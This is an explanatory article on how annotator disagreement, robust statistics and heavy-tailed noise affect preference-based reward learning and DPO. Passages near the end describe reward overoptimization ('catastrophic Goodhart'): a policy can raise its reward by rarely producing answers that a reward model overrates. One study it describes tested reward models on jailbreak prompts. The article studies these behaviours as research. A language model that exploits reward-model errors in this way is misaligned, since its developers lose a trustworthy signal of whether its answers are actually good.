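# Heavy-tailed annotator disagreement and robust aggregation in preference-based reward learning

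## How human comparisons become a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's opinions of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will choose, and training then pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, this way.

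Annotators often disagree when they make comparisons, partly through carelessness and partly because they want different things. The usual training procedure pools their choices as though one person had made them all. Researchers have begun to apply robust statistics, which limits how much a few bad observations can distort an estimate, to preference data. Whether that is a good idea depends on what causes the unusual choices, and judging this requires first understanding how a choice becomes a reward.

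### One comparison, from annotator to policy

A preference dataset is a long list of preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two answers and an annotator's choice between them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer.

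A preference pair records which answer won but not by how much. Getting numbers out of it takes an assumption about how people choose, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It supposes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that an annotator picks answer A over answer B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

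The function $\sigma$ is the logistic curve. If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the answer with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it a 95% chance. The probabilities depend only on differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change them.

The Bradley-Terry model has some disagreement built in. An annotator who follows it perfectly will still sometimes choose the worse answer, and will do so almost half the time when the two answers are close in quality. In a simulation in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Bradley-Terry noise alone made 33.6% of 300,000 labels differ from their noiseless versions. That percentage depends on how far apart the simulated rewards were, so it isn't a base rate for real datasets, but it does mean that a label favouring the worse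 answer is weak evidence of a problem with the annotator.

A reward model is a neural network that computes the reward $r$. Engineers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that returns a single number. They then train the network to maximize the probability of the observed choices. The loss on one preference pair is $-\log \sigma(m)$, where the margin $m$ is the reward of the answer the annotator chose minus the reward of the other.

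Suppose the reward model gives GPT-4's answer a 2 and the Flan answer, Jacob Zuma, a 0. If the annotator preferred GPT-4's answer, the margin $m$ is 2 and the loss is 0.13. If the annotator chose Jacob Zuma instead, the margin is −2 and the loss is 2.13. The strength of each pair's effect on the network depends on the slope of the loss, which has size $\sigma(-m)$. The slope is 0.12 in the first case and 0.88, close to its maximum of 1, in the second. Labels that contradict the reward model therefore change it much more than labels it already predicts. This is desirable when the labels are right, but it gives wrong labels more influence than their number suggests.

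After that the reward model takes the annotators' place. The language model in training, known as the policy and written $\pi$, produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the policy near a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the language model as it stood before this stage:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

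The KL term measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

It is possible to skip the separate reward model, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed. The objective above has an exact solution, in which $\pi(y|x)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving this for $r$ gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That term cancels as soon as one subtracts one reward from another, and Bradley-Terry needs nothing but differences. With $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the other, the margin becomes

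$$m = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

and the loss is again $-\log \sigma(m)$. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on this loss directly. It rests on the same assumption about how people choose, and a contradicted label again gets the weight $\sigma(-m)$.

### What pooling does to disagreement

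Neither version of the loss accounts for which annotator gave each label. As Liu and colleagues point out, the formula implicitly assumes that all annotators share one preference mechanism. Training therefore fits a single reward model to everyone's pooled labels.

Take a single pair of answers and 100 annotators, of whom 70 choose A. Let $d$ be the reward of A minus the reward of B. The 70 labels have margin $d$ and the other 30 have margin $-d$, so the total loss is $-70\log\sigma(d) - 30\log\sigma(-d)$. It is smallest where $\sigma(d) = 0.7$, which gives $d = \log(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85. Quite different groups of people could have produced this number:

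- All 100 find A better by 0.85 and choose with ordinary Bradley-Terry noise.
- All 100 think A is far better, and 30 of them clicked the wrong button.
- Forty read carefully and always choose A, while sixty toss a coin.
- Seventy firmly prefer A, thirty just as firmly prefer B, and all of them would choose the same way tomorrow.

More annotators of the same kind don't help. With 7,000 choices out of 10,000 the answer is still 0.85.

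The outcome is harder to predict in real datasets, which have many answers. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) treat the annotator's identity as "hidden context", something that affects the label but is not an input to the reward model. They proved that if the comparisons cover all pairs of answers evenly, the pooled fit ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability of beating another answer. Borda count reflects how often people prefer an answer but loses most of the information about how much they care.

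Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, but the information matters enormously to the poorer students. With made-up numbers, if mentioning the grants leaves 80 students 1 unit worse off each and 20 students 10 units better off each, the average student gains 1.2 units, yet the pooled fit still favours leaving the grants out. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't treat this as a plain defect, because giving full weight to whoever holds the most extreme preferences could also be quite dangerous.

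DPO has the same problem. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that a mixture of different Bradley-Terry annotators does not in general follow a Bradley-Terry model, so DPO fits the wrong model. In one example, three equally common kinds of reader judge summaries. The first gives long, medium and short summaries rewards of 4, 1 and 0, the second gives them 0, 1 and 4, and the third gives them 0, 1 and 0. Long and short summaries both average 1.33 and medium ones average 1, yet DPO ranks medium first. In another example, raising the share of a third answer in the comparison data from 2% to 4% swaps DPO's order of the other two, although nobody's preferences have changed.

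Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always recover even the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, however many it gets. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that pairwise choices alone do not identify the hidden types of annotator, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more answers. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) points out that a forced choice between two answers also hides the people who had no preference, so part of the apparent disagreement may be indifference.

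Knowing which annotator gave each label helps. Shirali and colleagues partially corrected DPO just by matching each preference pair with a second one from the same annotator. So the first thing to look for in a preference dataset is a column of annotator IDs.

### One wild value

A dataset of ten numbers can illustrate the basic ideas of robust statistics. In *Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1973) returned to a 1905 experiment on two sleeping drugs, which many textbooks had copied as an example of normally distributed data. The differences between the drugs were 4.6, 2.4, 1.8, 1.4, 1.3, 1.3, 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.0, with a mean of 1.58 and a median of 1.30. The 4.6 looks out of place, and without it the mean drops to 1.24. If a clerk had misplaced the decimal point and written 46, the mean would rise to 5.72, far above the other nine values, but the median would still be 1.30.

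The contamination rate, $\varepsilon$, is the assumed share of the data that does not come from the model being fitted. In the classic version, which Peter Huber introduced in 1964, each observation comes from the assumed distribution with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and from an arbitrary one with probability $\varepsilon$. Hampel gathered the figures he could find for engineering, medical and seismological data and concluded that 5 to 10% wrong values were usual.

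Influence is how far a small amount of added data of a given kind moves the estimate. On the mean, the influence of a value grows without limit as the value gets wilder. On the median it levels off, and 4.6, 46 and 46,000 all have the same effect. (Some methods go further and let the influence of extreme points fall back to zero.)

The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest share of bad data that can push its estimate arbitrarily far off. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) gives a breakdown point of $1/(N+1)$ for the mean of $N$ good values, since adding one bad value is enough, and one half for the median. A high breakdown point does not by itself make an estimator useful, since an estimator that always returns 3 has a breakdown point of 1.

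Even with a robust estimator, contamination leaves some error that more data can't remove, whereas the error from ordinary noise shrinks to zero as data grows. For the mean of a bell curve, the remaining error is at least of the order of $\varepsilon$. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) explains why. If the centres of two bell curves differ by about $\varepsilon$, an adversary can mix a little junk into each so that the two mixtures are identical, and then nobody can tell which curve the uncontaminated data came from.

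Contamination also differs from a heavy tail, although the two can look alike in a plot. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) treats them as separate problems. Under contamination, some of the data comes from outside the distribution of interest, whereas heavy-tailed data all comes from that distribution, which often produces extreme values.

### Flips, corruption and honest differences

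A preference label can't be 46. It is A or B, and there are several ways for it to depart from the pooled model.

The mildest kind of label noise is the random flip, which reverses each label with probability $\varepsilon$ regardless of the question. A's expected share of the labels becomes $(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(d) + \varepsilon(1-\sigma(d))$. If $\varepsilon$ is below one half, the better answer keeps its majority, but the estimated reward differences shrink. At a flip rate of 10%, even a unanimous preference becomes a 90 to 10 split, and the pooled fit estimates a reward difference of 2.2 when it should be much larger.

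Arbitrary corruption is worse. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026) define it for preference data as an attacker inspecting the dataset and changing up to a share $\varepsilon$ of the pairs at will. The attacker can change the labels, the features of the items being compared, or both. They call this Huber contamination, but in Kamath's terms it is the stronger kind, because Huber's adversary can only add data and does so without seeing the dataset. The damage depends heavily on which pairs are changed. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs, changing 1% does little if those 100 pairs are spread evenly. If they are all the pairs on one topic, the reward model learns that topic backwards, while the overall statistics hardly change.

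When annotators' preferences honestly differ, no label is wrong. Annotators of type $u$ have their own reward $r_u$, and the share choosing A is the average of $\sigma(r_u(x,A) - r_u(x,B))$ over the types. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement from lapses of attention or unclear guidelines as noise to find and fix, and disagreement on tasks where people must draw on their own beliefs and experience as signal to record.

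Huber's formula does not distinguish mistakes from real disagreement. If $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and the "anything at all" is people who prefer B, the formula is the same whether those people slipped or meant it. Some of the robustness literature doesn't try to separate the two either. Mandal and colleagues, for example, list "inherent human subjectivity" among the sources of noise that make reward estimation hard. Hampel was more careful in 1973. He warned that robust methods do not apply when the members of a population truly vary and the quantity one wants is their average, as with incomes. Without a suitable model of the whole distribution, his only advice was to take great care with the tails and otherwise to "hope and pray".

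### What the policy makes of the reward

A reward difference of 0.85 is a good summary of a 70–30 split for predicting choices, but training also optimizes the policy against the reward model. By the exact solution above, the policy's odds of giving A rather than B are the reference model's odds times $\exp(0.85/\beta)$. If A and B are equally likely under the reference model, then with $\beta = 1$ the policy gives them in the ratio 7 to 3, matching the annotators. With $\beta = 0.1$ the ratio is about 4,800 to 1, so the policy almost never gives B, even though thirty people chose it.

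Optimization also amplifies the reward model's errors. It favors the highest-scoring answers, which tend to include those the reward model overrates. The policy drifts towards kinds of answer that were rare in the preference data, so the reward model had little chance to learn how to score them. Liu and colleagues warn that, for both reasons, good accuracy on held-out comparisons does not guarantee a good policy.

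Siththaranjan and colleagues measured a case of this on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, which are meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often the harmful answer scored higher than a safe one. This happened on 3.7% of the prompts for the model trained only on harmlessness labels, 52.4% for the model trained only on helpfulness labels, and 25.1% for the model trained on both. On ordinary prompts, the model trained on both picked the more helpful answer 68.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the helpfulness-only model. Anyone who checked only this accuracy would have seen a 4.4-point drop and missed the jailbreak failures.

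## What a heavy tail means when the label is a choice between two answers

A label that can only be A or B has no extreme values, so a heavy tail in preference data has to lie elsewhere. It could be in the noise behind each choice, the variation in reliability between annotators, the rewards fitted to each annotator, or the numerical ratings if the dataset has them.

In the strict sense, a distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write $\bar F(x)$ for the probability of a value above $x$ and require $\bar F(x)/e^{-tx}$ to grow without bound as $x$ increases, for every positive $t$.

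The logistic distribution fails this test because its tail shrinks like $e^{-x}$, so the ratio goes to zero for any $t$ below 1. The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose tail shrinks only like $1/x$, passes. Any distribution with a maximum value fails, since $\bar F$ is zero beyond it.

### Noise behind a single choice

One can derive the Bradley-Terry model from a simple account of noisy judgment. The annotator feels a utility for each answer, equal to its reward plus random noise, and picks the answer that feels better. With $d$ as before for the reward difference, let $\varepsilon_A$ and $\varepsilon_B$ be the noise terms. The annotator picks A if $\varepsilon_B < \varepsilon_A + d$. Suppose both terms are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below $z$ is $\exp(-e^{-z})$. Averaging over the possible values $a$ of $\varepsilon_A$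 gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-a}\,e^{-e^{-a}}\,e^{-e^{-(a+d)}}\,da = \int_0^\infty e^{-t(1+e^{-d})}\,dt = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}},$$

where the second step substitutes $t = e^{-a}$. This is the logistic curve.

A different kind of noise gives a different curve, or link, from reward differences to probabilities. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Aggregate Observations*, list several. Normal noise gives the model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. Cauchy noise gives an arctangent,

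$$P(A \succ B) = \frac12 + \frac1\pi \arctan\frac{d}{s},$$

where $s$ is the sum of the two noise scales. Ali and Aslam (2020), in *Paired Comparisons Modeling using t-Distribution with Bayesian Analysis*, use the Student-t distribution, which has a parameter $\nu$ that controls the tail. It is the Cauchy distribution at $\nu = 1$ and approaches the normal as $\nu$ grows.

A third approach keeps the logistic curve and adds lapses, which are answers unrelated to the question. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, on the grounds that people make some mistakes however obvious the right answer is. Half of the random answers are right by luck, so this amounts to flipping 5% of the labels. The simulated annotators in *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, also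 combine Bradley-Terry noise with flips. Christiano and colleagues did not explain how they chose 10%, and *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) fits the rate to data instead.

The table gives the chance that an annotator picks the answer with the lower reward. The first four links have the same slope at $d = 0$, so $s = 4/\pi$ for the Cauchy. The last row mixes 90% Bradley-Terry choices with 10% random ones.

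| Noise | $d=2$ | $d=4$ | $d=6$ | $d=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10.5% | 0.6% | 0.01% | about 0 |
| Logistic (Bradley-Terry) | 11.9% | 1.8% | 0.25% | 0.005% |
| Student-t, $\nu=3$ | 13.3% | 3.6% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Cauchy | 18.0% | 9.8% | 6.7% | 4.0% |
| Logistic with 10% lapses | 15.7% | 6.6% | 5.2% | 5.0% |

Under the logistic link, each extra unit of reward eventually divides the chance of a wrong choice by 2.7. Under the Cauchy link, the difference has to double to halve it. With lapses the chance never falls below 5%. So if a label contradicts a reward difference of 6, it is a 1-in-400 event under Bradley-Terry and a 1-in-15 event under the Cauchy link, and a fit based on Bradley-Terry will move much further to accommodate it. (Several of the bounded losses used in robust training amount to choosing a heavier tail here.)

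Finding out which link is right takes comparisons among at least three answers, because each link can match a 70–30 split on a single pair with some value of $d$. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 88% of the time and B to C 88% of the time. The reward difference between A and C is the sum of the other two differences, so Bradley-Terry predicts that annotators will prefer A to C 98.2% of the time, while the Cauchy link predicts 93.8% and the lapse model 94.4%. A few hundred comparisons of A with C could rule out Bradley-Terry, but distinguishing the Cauchy link from the lapse model would take thousands.

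Ali and Aslam fitted the Student-t model to citations among four statistics journals, treating each citation as a vote for the cited journal. The heavy-tailed values $\nu$ = 2, 3 and 4 fit best, but the journals ranked in the same order at every $\nu$ they tried. This is weak evidence about annotators, because the data come down to six percentages and citing a journal is not much like judging two answers, but it illustrates that the tail can affect the distances between items without affecting their order. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) fits the noise, as a mixture of three normal curves, together with the person's preferences, so it doesn't have to choose a link in advance.

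The scale of the noise is harder to learn than its shape. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) lets the noise scale $q$ vary from prompt to prompt, so the probability becomes $\sigma(d/q)$. Doubling both $d$ and $q$ leaves this probability unchanged. If annotators split 60–40 on a prompt, the answers may be nearly equal in quality, or they may be very different but hard to judge. Collecting more binary choices on that prompt cannot distinguish these cases.

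Lapse rates may also depend on working conditions. Psychologists who study perception fit curves with a separate lapse rate at each end. In the theoretical model of *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026), higher incentives lower both rates and make people more sensitive to real differences. If annotators behave the same way, a lapse rate estimated on one project may not apply to another that pays differently.

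### Reliability that varies between annotators

So far every annotator has had the same noise. *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives each annotator $u$ an accuracy parameter $\gamma_u$ and divides that annotator's noise by it. With Gumbel noise, the probability of choosing A becomes $\sigma(\gamma_u d)$. An annotator with $\gamma_u = 1$ follows the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, one with $\gamma_u = 0$ chooses at random, and one with a negative $\gamma_u$ tends to pick the answer with the lower reward. Jin and colleagues call the last type adversarial. But if most annotators like long answers, someone who honestly prefers short ones will also get a negative $\gamma_u$ on pairs that differ mainly in length.

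An earlier model, Crowd-BT, instead gives each annotator a fixed probability of flipping the label, so the two models make different predictions for easy pairs. An annotator with $\gamma_u = 0.5$ chooses the worse answer 27% of the time at $d = 2$ but only 5% of the time at $d = 6$. Under Crowd-BT, an annotator who flips 10% of labels is wrong at least 10% of the time, even on the most obvious pair.

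Differences between annotators can produce exactly the same pooled data as heavy-tailed noise within each annotator. If everyone's noise is normal but $\gamma_u^2$ varies across annotators according to a gamma distribution, the pooled choices follow a Student-t link. If 10% of annotators always toss a coin and the rest follow Bradley-Terry, the pooled percentages match the lapse model in the table, where everybody answers at random 10% of the time. Removing annotators would fix the data only if the random answers all came from the coin-tossers. You need annotator IDs to tell the two cases apart, and the next section covers what researchers have found by using them.

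### A tail made by the estimator

With annotator IDs, one can fit a separate reward to each person and look for outliers. Suppose the reward depends only on length, with weight $w$, and an annotator compares ten pairs in which one answer is one unit longer than the other. An annotator who picks the longer answer 8 times gets an estimate of $w = \log(8/2)$, about 1.4, and one who picks it 9 times gets 2.2. If an annotator picks it all 10 times, the estimate is infinite, because the loss $10\log(1+e^{-w})$ keeps falling as $w$ grows.

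Infinite estimates are common with small samples. An annotator whose true weight is 2 picks the longer answer 88% of the time, so the chance of picking it ten times in a row is 28%. Among 100 such annotators with ten comparisons each, about 28 would get infinite estimates. In practice the software stops at a large number that depends on its settings, so a histogram of the estimates shows a long tail even though the annotators don't differ. With 50 comparisons each, the chance of an unbroken run falls to 0.2%.

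Statisticians call this separation, and *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* sets out when it occurs. It is more likely when the reward has many features. A reward with ten features can fit any ten labels perfectly, unless some of the comparisons are redundant.

Lester Ford published the condition for finite estimates in 1957 for the case where each answer has its own reward instead of a set of features. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) explains that, if an arrow is drawn from the winner to the loser of every comparison, a finite and unique estimate exists only if one can follow the arrows from any answer to any other. An answer that wins all its comparisons breaks this condition, since no arrow leads to it. An annotator who ranks the answers perfectly consistently also breaks it. The most careful annotators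 can therefore end up with the most extreme estimates, so deleting outliers at this stage may remove those annotators.

The usual remedy is to penalize large weights. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) fits each new user with a logistic regression that includes such a penalty. In the example of ten out of ten, adding $w^2/2$ to the loss gives an estimate of 1.6, and adding a tenth of that gives 3.4, so the penalty largely determines how long the tail looks. *PEBS* (2026) adjusts reward scores for each annotator in the PRISM dataset using partial pooling, which pulls individual estimates towards those of the group. The pull is usually strongest for annotators with few labels. This removes false outliers but can also hide a real one, so it makes sense to check whether an apparent outlier remains after the annotator has labelled more pairs.

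### Accuracies and ratings

Reliability is often reported as accuracy, the share of an annotator's labels that match some reference. Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so its distribution can't be heavy-tailed by the strict definition. A "long tail" of poor annotators means that most accuracies cluster around, say, 90% and a few stretch down to 50%. The distribution for the same annotators could meet the strict definition if reliability were measured by the size of their noise, because someone who labels by coin toss has an accuracy of 50% but infinitely large noise in the model of Jin and colleagues.

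The same goes for ratings from 0 to 100. If 99 people rate an answer 80 and one rates it 0, the mean drops by 0.8, and no single rating could lower it further. An error like Hampel's misplaced decimal point can happen only if the rating form accepts numbers outside the range. A bounded quantity can still be heavy-tailed in a looser sense. Kwa and colleagues, who face the same problem with reward model outputs, call it effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve fits it well over its range.

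Rescaling can create extreme values that the ratings did not have. Analysts often standardize ratings by subtracting each annotator's mean and dividing by that annotator's standard deviation, because some people use the whole scale and others only part of it. If an annotator gives 99 answers a 50 and one answer a 51, standardizing puts the 51 at 9.9 standard deviations above the mean, and a one-point difference becomes the most extreme value in the dataset.

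### Why near-unanimous pairs are fragile

Even when estimates are finite and annotators are well-behaved, a few labels can greatly change the estimated reward difference for pairs where nearly everyone agrees. Under Bradley-Terry, this difference is $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the share of annotators choosing A. If 50 of 100 annotators choose A, one more vote for A changes the difference by 0.04. Going from 98 votes to 99 raises it from 3.9 to 4.6, and the hundredth vote makes it infinite.

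In *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, Xu and Kankanhalli (2024) worked out how this affects comparisons missing from the data. Suppose annotators prefer A to C 99% of the time and B to C 98% of the time, and nobody has compared A with B. The model has to predict that comparison by subtracting one large reward difference from another. If training noise makes the fitted probability for A over C 98.01%, the model gives A a 50% chance of beating B. If it makes the probability 99.99%, the chance is 99.5%. (Xu and Kankanhalli print 0.96 for the second case, but their formula gives 0.995.) Both fits are within one percentage point of the data, but their predictions for A over B differ by about 50 points.

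They proved that any smooth link that rises symmetrically from 0 to 1 has this weakness, including the Cauchy. The Cauchy link is worse in one respect. A 70–30 split implies a reward difference of about 0.9 under either link, but a 99–1 split implies 4.6 under the logistic and 40 under the Cauchy with $s = 4/\pi$. Heavier-tailed noise makes a surprising label more likely, so the fitted rewards have to be further apart to explain near-unanimity.

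To see whether the problem appears in a language model, Xu and Kankanhalli trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on made-up preferences among dogs, cats and birds. They fixed the preference within one pair at 99%, varied a second from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 points, and left out the third. The trained model's preferences swung from near 0 to near 1 with fairly small changes in the data. Some swings came where the theory didn't predict them, so the experiment supports the general concern better than it supports the exact formula. Xu and Kankanhalli attribute these swings to possible biases in the language model and difficulties in optimization.

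They conclude that one must choose between representing strong preferences accurately and predicting unseen pairs stably. They suggest accepting the instability in a model that only suppresses unsafe behaviour in a narrow area, but weakening strong preferences when the model is general-purpose. Collecting rankings of three or more answers also helps, but each label costs more.

### Heavy-tailed reward scores

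A separate literature on heavy-tailed rewards in RLHF is easy to confuse with the one on annotators. It concerns the scores a finished reward model gives to a language model's answers, and what happens when training pushes the policy towards the highest scores, whatever the source of the reward model's errors.

Kwa and colleagues split the reward into true utility plus an error. They proved that if the scores are heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the reference is arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy can do this by very rarely producing answers with enormous scores. Suppose a policy gives answers scoring a million with probability 1 in 100,000, which adds 10 to its average reward. The KL divergence is roughly $\alpha\log(\alpha/q)$, where $\alpha$ is the probability of such answers under the policy and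 $q$ is their probability under the reference model. If the tail shrinks like $1/x^2$, then $q$ is $10^{-12}$ and the KL divergence is about 0.00016. If the tail shrinks like $e^{-x}$, the KL divergence is about 10.

When the extreme scores come from error, such a policy may be no more useful than the reference model, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. If utility and error are independent and both have light tails, weakening the KL penalty can raise the true utility without limit, though Kwa and colleagues admit that independence is probably false in practice.

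Existing reward models look safer than the worst case. Kwa and colleagues used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat and found that the scores were roughly normally distributed. Its scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. They also searched directly for high-scoring inputs. Producing the best one 1% of the time would require 13 units of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

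In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace KL with Rényi divergence, which penalizes a policy more heavily for making a rare answer much more likely. They assume that the chance of a score beyond $t$ falls at least as fast as $\exp(-(t/K)^\theta)$ for some constant $K$. Normal tails have $\theta = 2$, and values below 1 allow heavy tails. If the Rényi divergence is at most $\epsilon$, the gain in average reward is bounded and grows no faster than about $\epsilon^{1/\theta}$. For best-of-$n$ sampling, where the system generates $n$ answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, the bound grows like $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$. These results limit how much the score can rise but don't guarantee that the answers improve.

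Ordinary reward models looked light-tailed on typical prompts, so Zhang, Li and colleagues made the tails heavier by raising the absolute value of each score to a power of 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on the altered scores and evaluated it with a stronger reward model. Under the KL penalty, the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed, while under the Rényi penalties they mostly rose and levelled off.

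The transformation never changes which of two answers scores higher, so a reward model can become much more dangerous to optimize against while agreeing with exactly as many annotator labels as before. Capping the scores removes their heavy tail, but it doesn't make any annotator more reliable.

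## Testing whether a few annotators account for the disagreement

Annotator IDs make it possible to check whether a few people cause most of the disagreement in a dataset. One estimates how often each annotator agrees with the others, then compares the spread of these scores with the spread expected by chance if all annotators were equally reliable. Two studies have measured annotator reliability on MultiPref, a large preference dataset, and both found a tail of low scorers, but neither tested how much of that tail was due to chance.

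### Collecting labels that overlap

The data should have one row per label, with the annotator's ID and separate codes for ties and skipped pairs, because skips can be mistaken for disagreement. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026), one annotator left most items blank, which explained a substantial part of the apparent disagreement. Filtering the items to correct for this also raised the agreement between two other annotators from 0.38 to 0.49 (where 1 is perfect agreement), probably because the remaining items were easier.

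An annotator's labels are only informative for this test if someone else labelled the same pairs. MultiPref is unusually well suited to the test. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two experts with relevant graduate degrees and two crowdworkers labelled each of its 10,461 preference pairs. The dataset has 227 annotators, and about 26% of their labels are ties.

HelpSteer2 is much less suitable. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that its roughly 1,000 annotators rarely worked on the same samples. Its makers collected up to five annotations per sample and kept the three that agreed most. They also removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others. In total, they and their vendor excluded about half of all annotations. This filtering may well improve the training data, but it also removes most of the tail of disagreement one would look for.

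The test also needs enough labels per pair, because when two annotators choose A and one chooses B, the B may be a wrong click. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) therefore uses only items with at least four annotators, which leaves 2,467 samples from HelpSteer2. It cites earlier work suggesting that two annotators making random mistakes might be 100 times less likely than one. That ratio fits an error rate of about 1%. If the error rate is 10%, two mistakes are only about ten times less likely than one, so even two dissenting labels are weak evidence of real disagreement.

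A fixed budget forces a choice between many annotators and many labels from each. The image dataset *dopanim* (2024) uses few annotators because it is difficult to analyse the behaviour of somebody who gave only a handful of labels. Taking a random subset of a finished dataset can cause the same problem by leaving some annotators with a single comparison. *ResponseRank* avoids this by adding one annotator's labels at a time until the subset is large enough.

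### Scoring each annotator against the rest

The simplest score is the share of an annotator's labels that match the majority of the other annotators on the same pair. Including the annotator's own vote would inflate the score. Even if three annotators chose their labels by tossing coins, each would agree with the majority of all three 75% of the time.

Measuring how often annotators agree with others understates the differences in their accuracy, because the others make mistakes too. Suppose there are no ties and typical annotators pick the correct answer 65% of the time, independently. The majority of three typical annotators is then right 72% of the time, and another typical annotator agrees with it 57% of the time. Someone who is right only 40% of the time still agrees with it 46% of the time, so a gap of 25 points in accuracy becomes a gap of 11 points in agreement. Algorithms that infer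 the correct labels and the annotators' reliabilities together try to correct for this.

Overall agreement statistics don't show whether a few annotators account for the disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Both values are low, but they could be just as low if all annotators contributed equally to the disagreement.

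### How much spread comes from luck

Suppose MultiPref's 227 annotators each matched the correct label 65% of the time, and that the correct labels were known. If each labelled 20 pairs, the fraction they got right would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.65 \times 0.35/20}$, or 0.107. Each annotator would have a 0.6% chance of getting seven or fewer right, which is a score below 0.4. We would therefore expect 1.4 of the 227 annotators to score below 0.4, worse than guessing, despite being as good as everyone else.

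| Labels per annotator | Standard deviation from luck | Expected number below 0.4, out of 227 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.21 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 6 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 184 | 0.04 | practically none |

The last row uses MultiPref's actual average of 184 labels per annotator. With that many labels, a score below 0.4 is almost certainly not due to chance, but with ten labels it could easily be.

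One can test all the annotators at once. If annotator $j$ has $n_j$ labels and score $a_j$, and the overall average is $p$, then

$$Q = \sum_j \frac{n_j\,(a_j - p)^2}{p(1-p)}$$

is close to the number of annotators minus one when everyone is equally good. For 227 annotators that is 226, and luck alone pushes $Q$ above 262 only about 5% of the time.

This formula assumes that all pairs are equally hard, which is never true. An annotator who happened to get the difficult pairs will look unreliable. Shuffling the labels avoids the problem. Within each pair, keep the labels as they are but reassign them at random among the people who labelled that pair, then recalculate everyone's score. Repeating this a thousand times gives a range of results for data with the same pairs, the same disagreements and the same number of labels per annotator, but no lasting differences between annotators. If the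 real data has seven annotators below 0.4 and the shuffled versions usually have six, there is no tail to explain. (For MultiPref it makes sense to shuffle the experts and the crowdworkers separately, since otherwise a difference between the two groups would count as a difference between individuals.)

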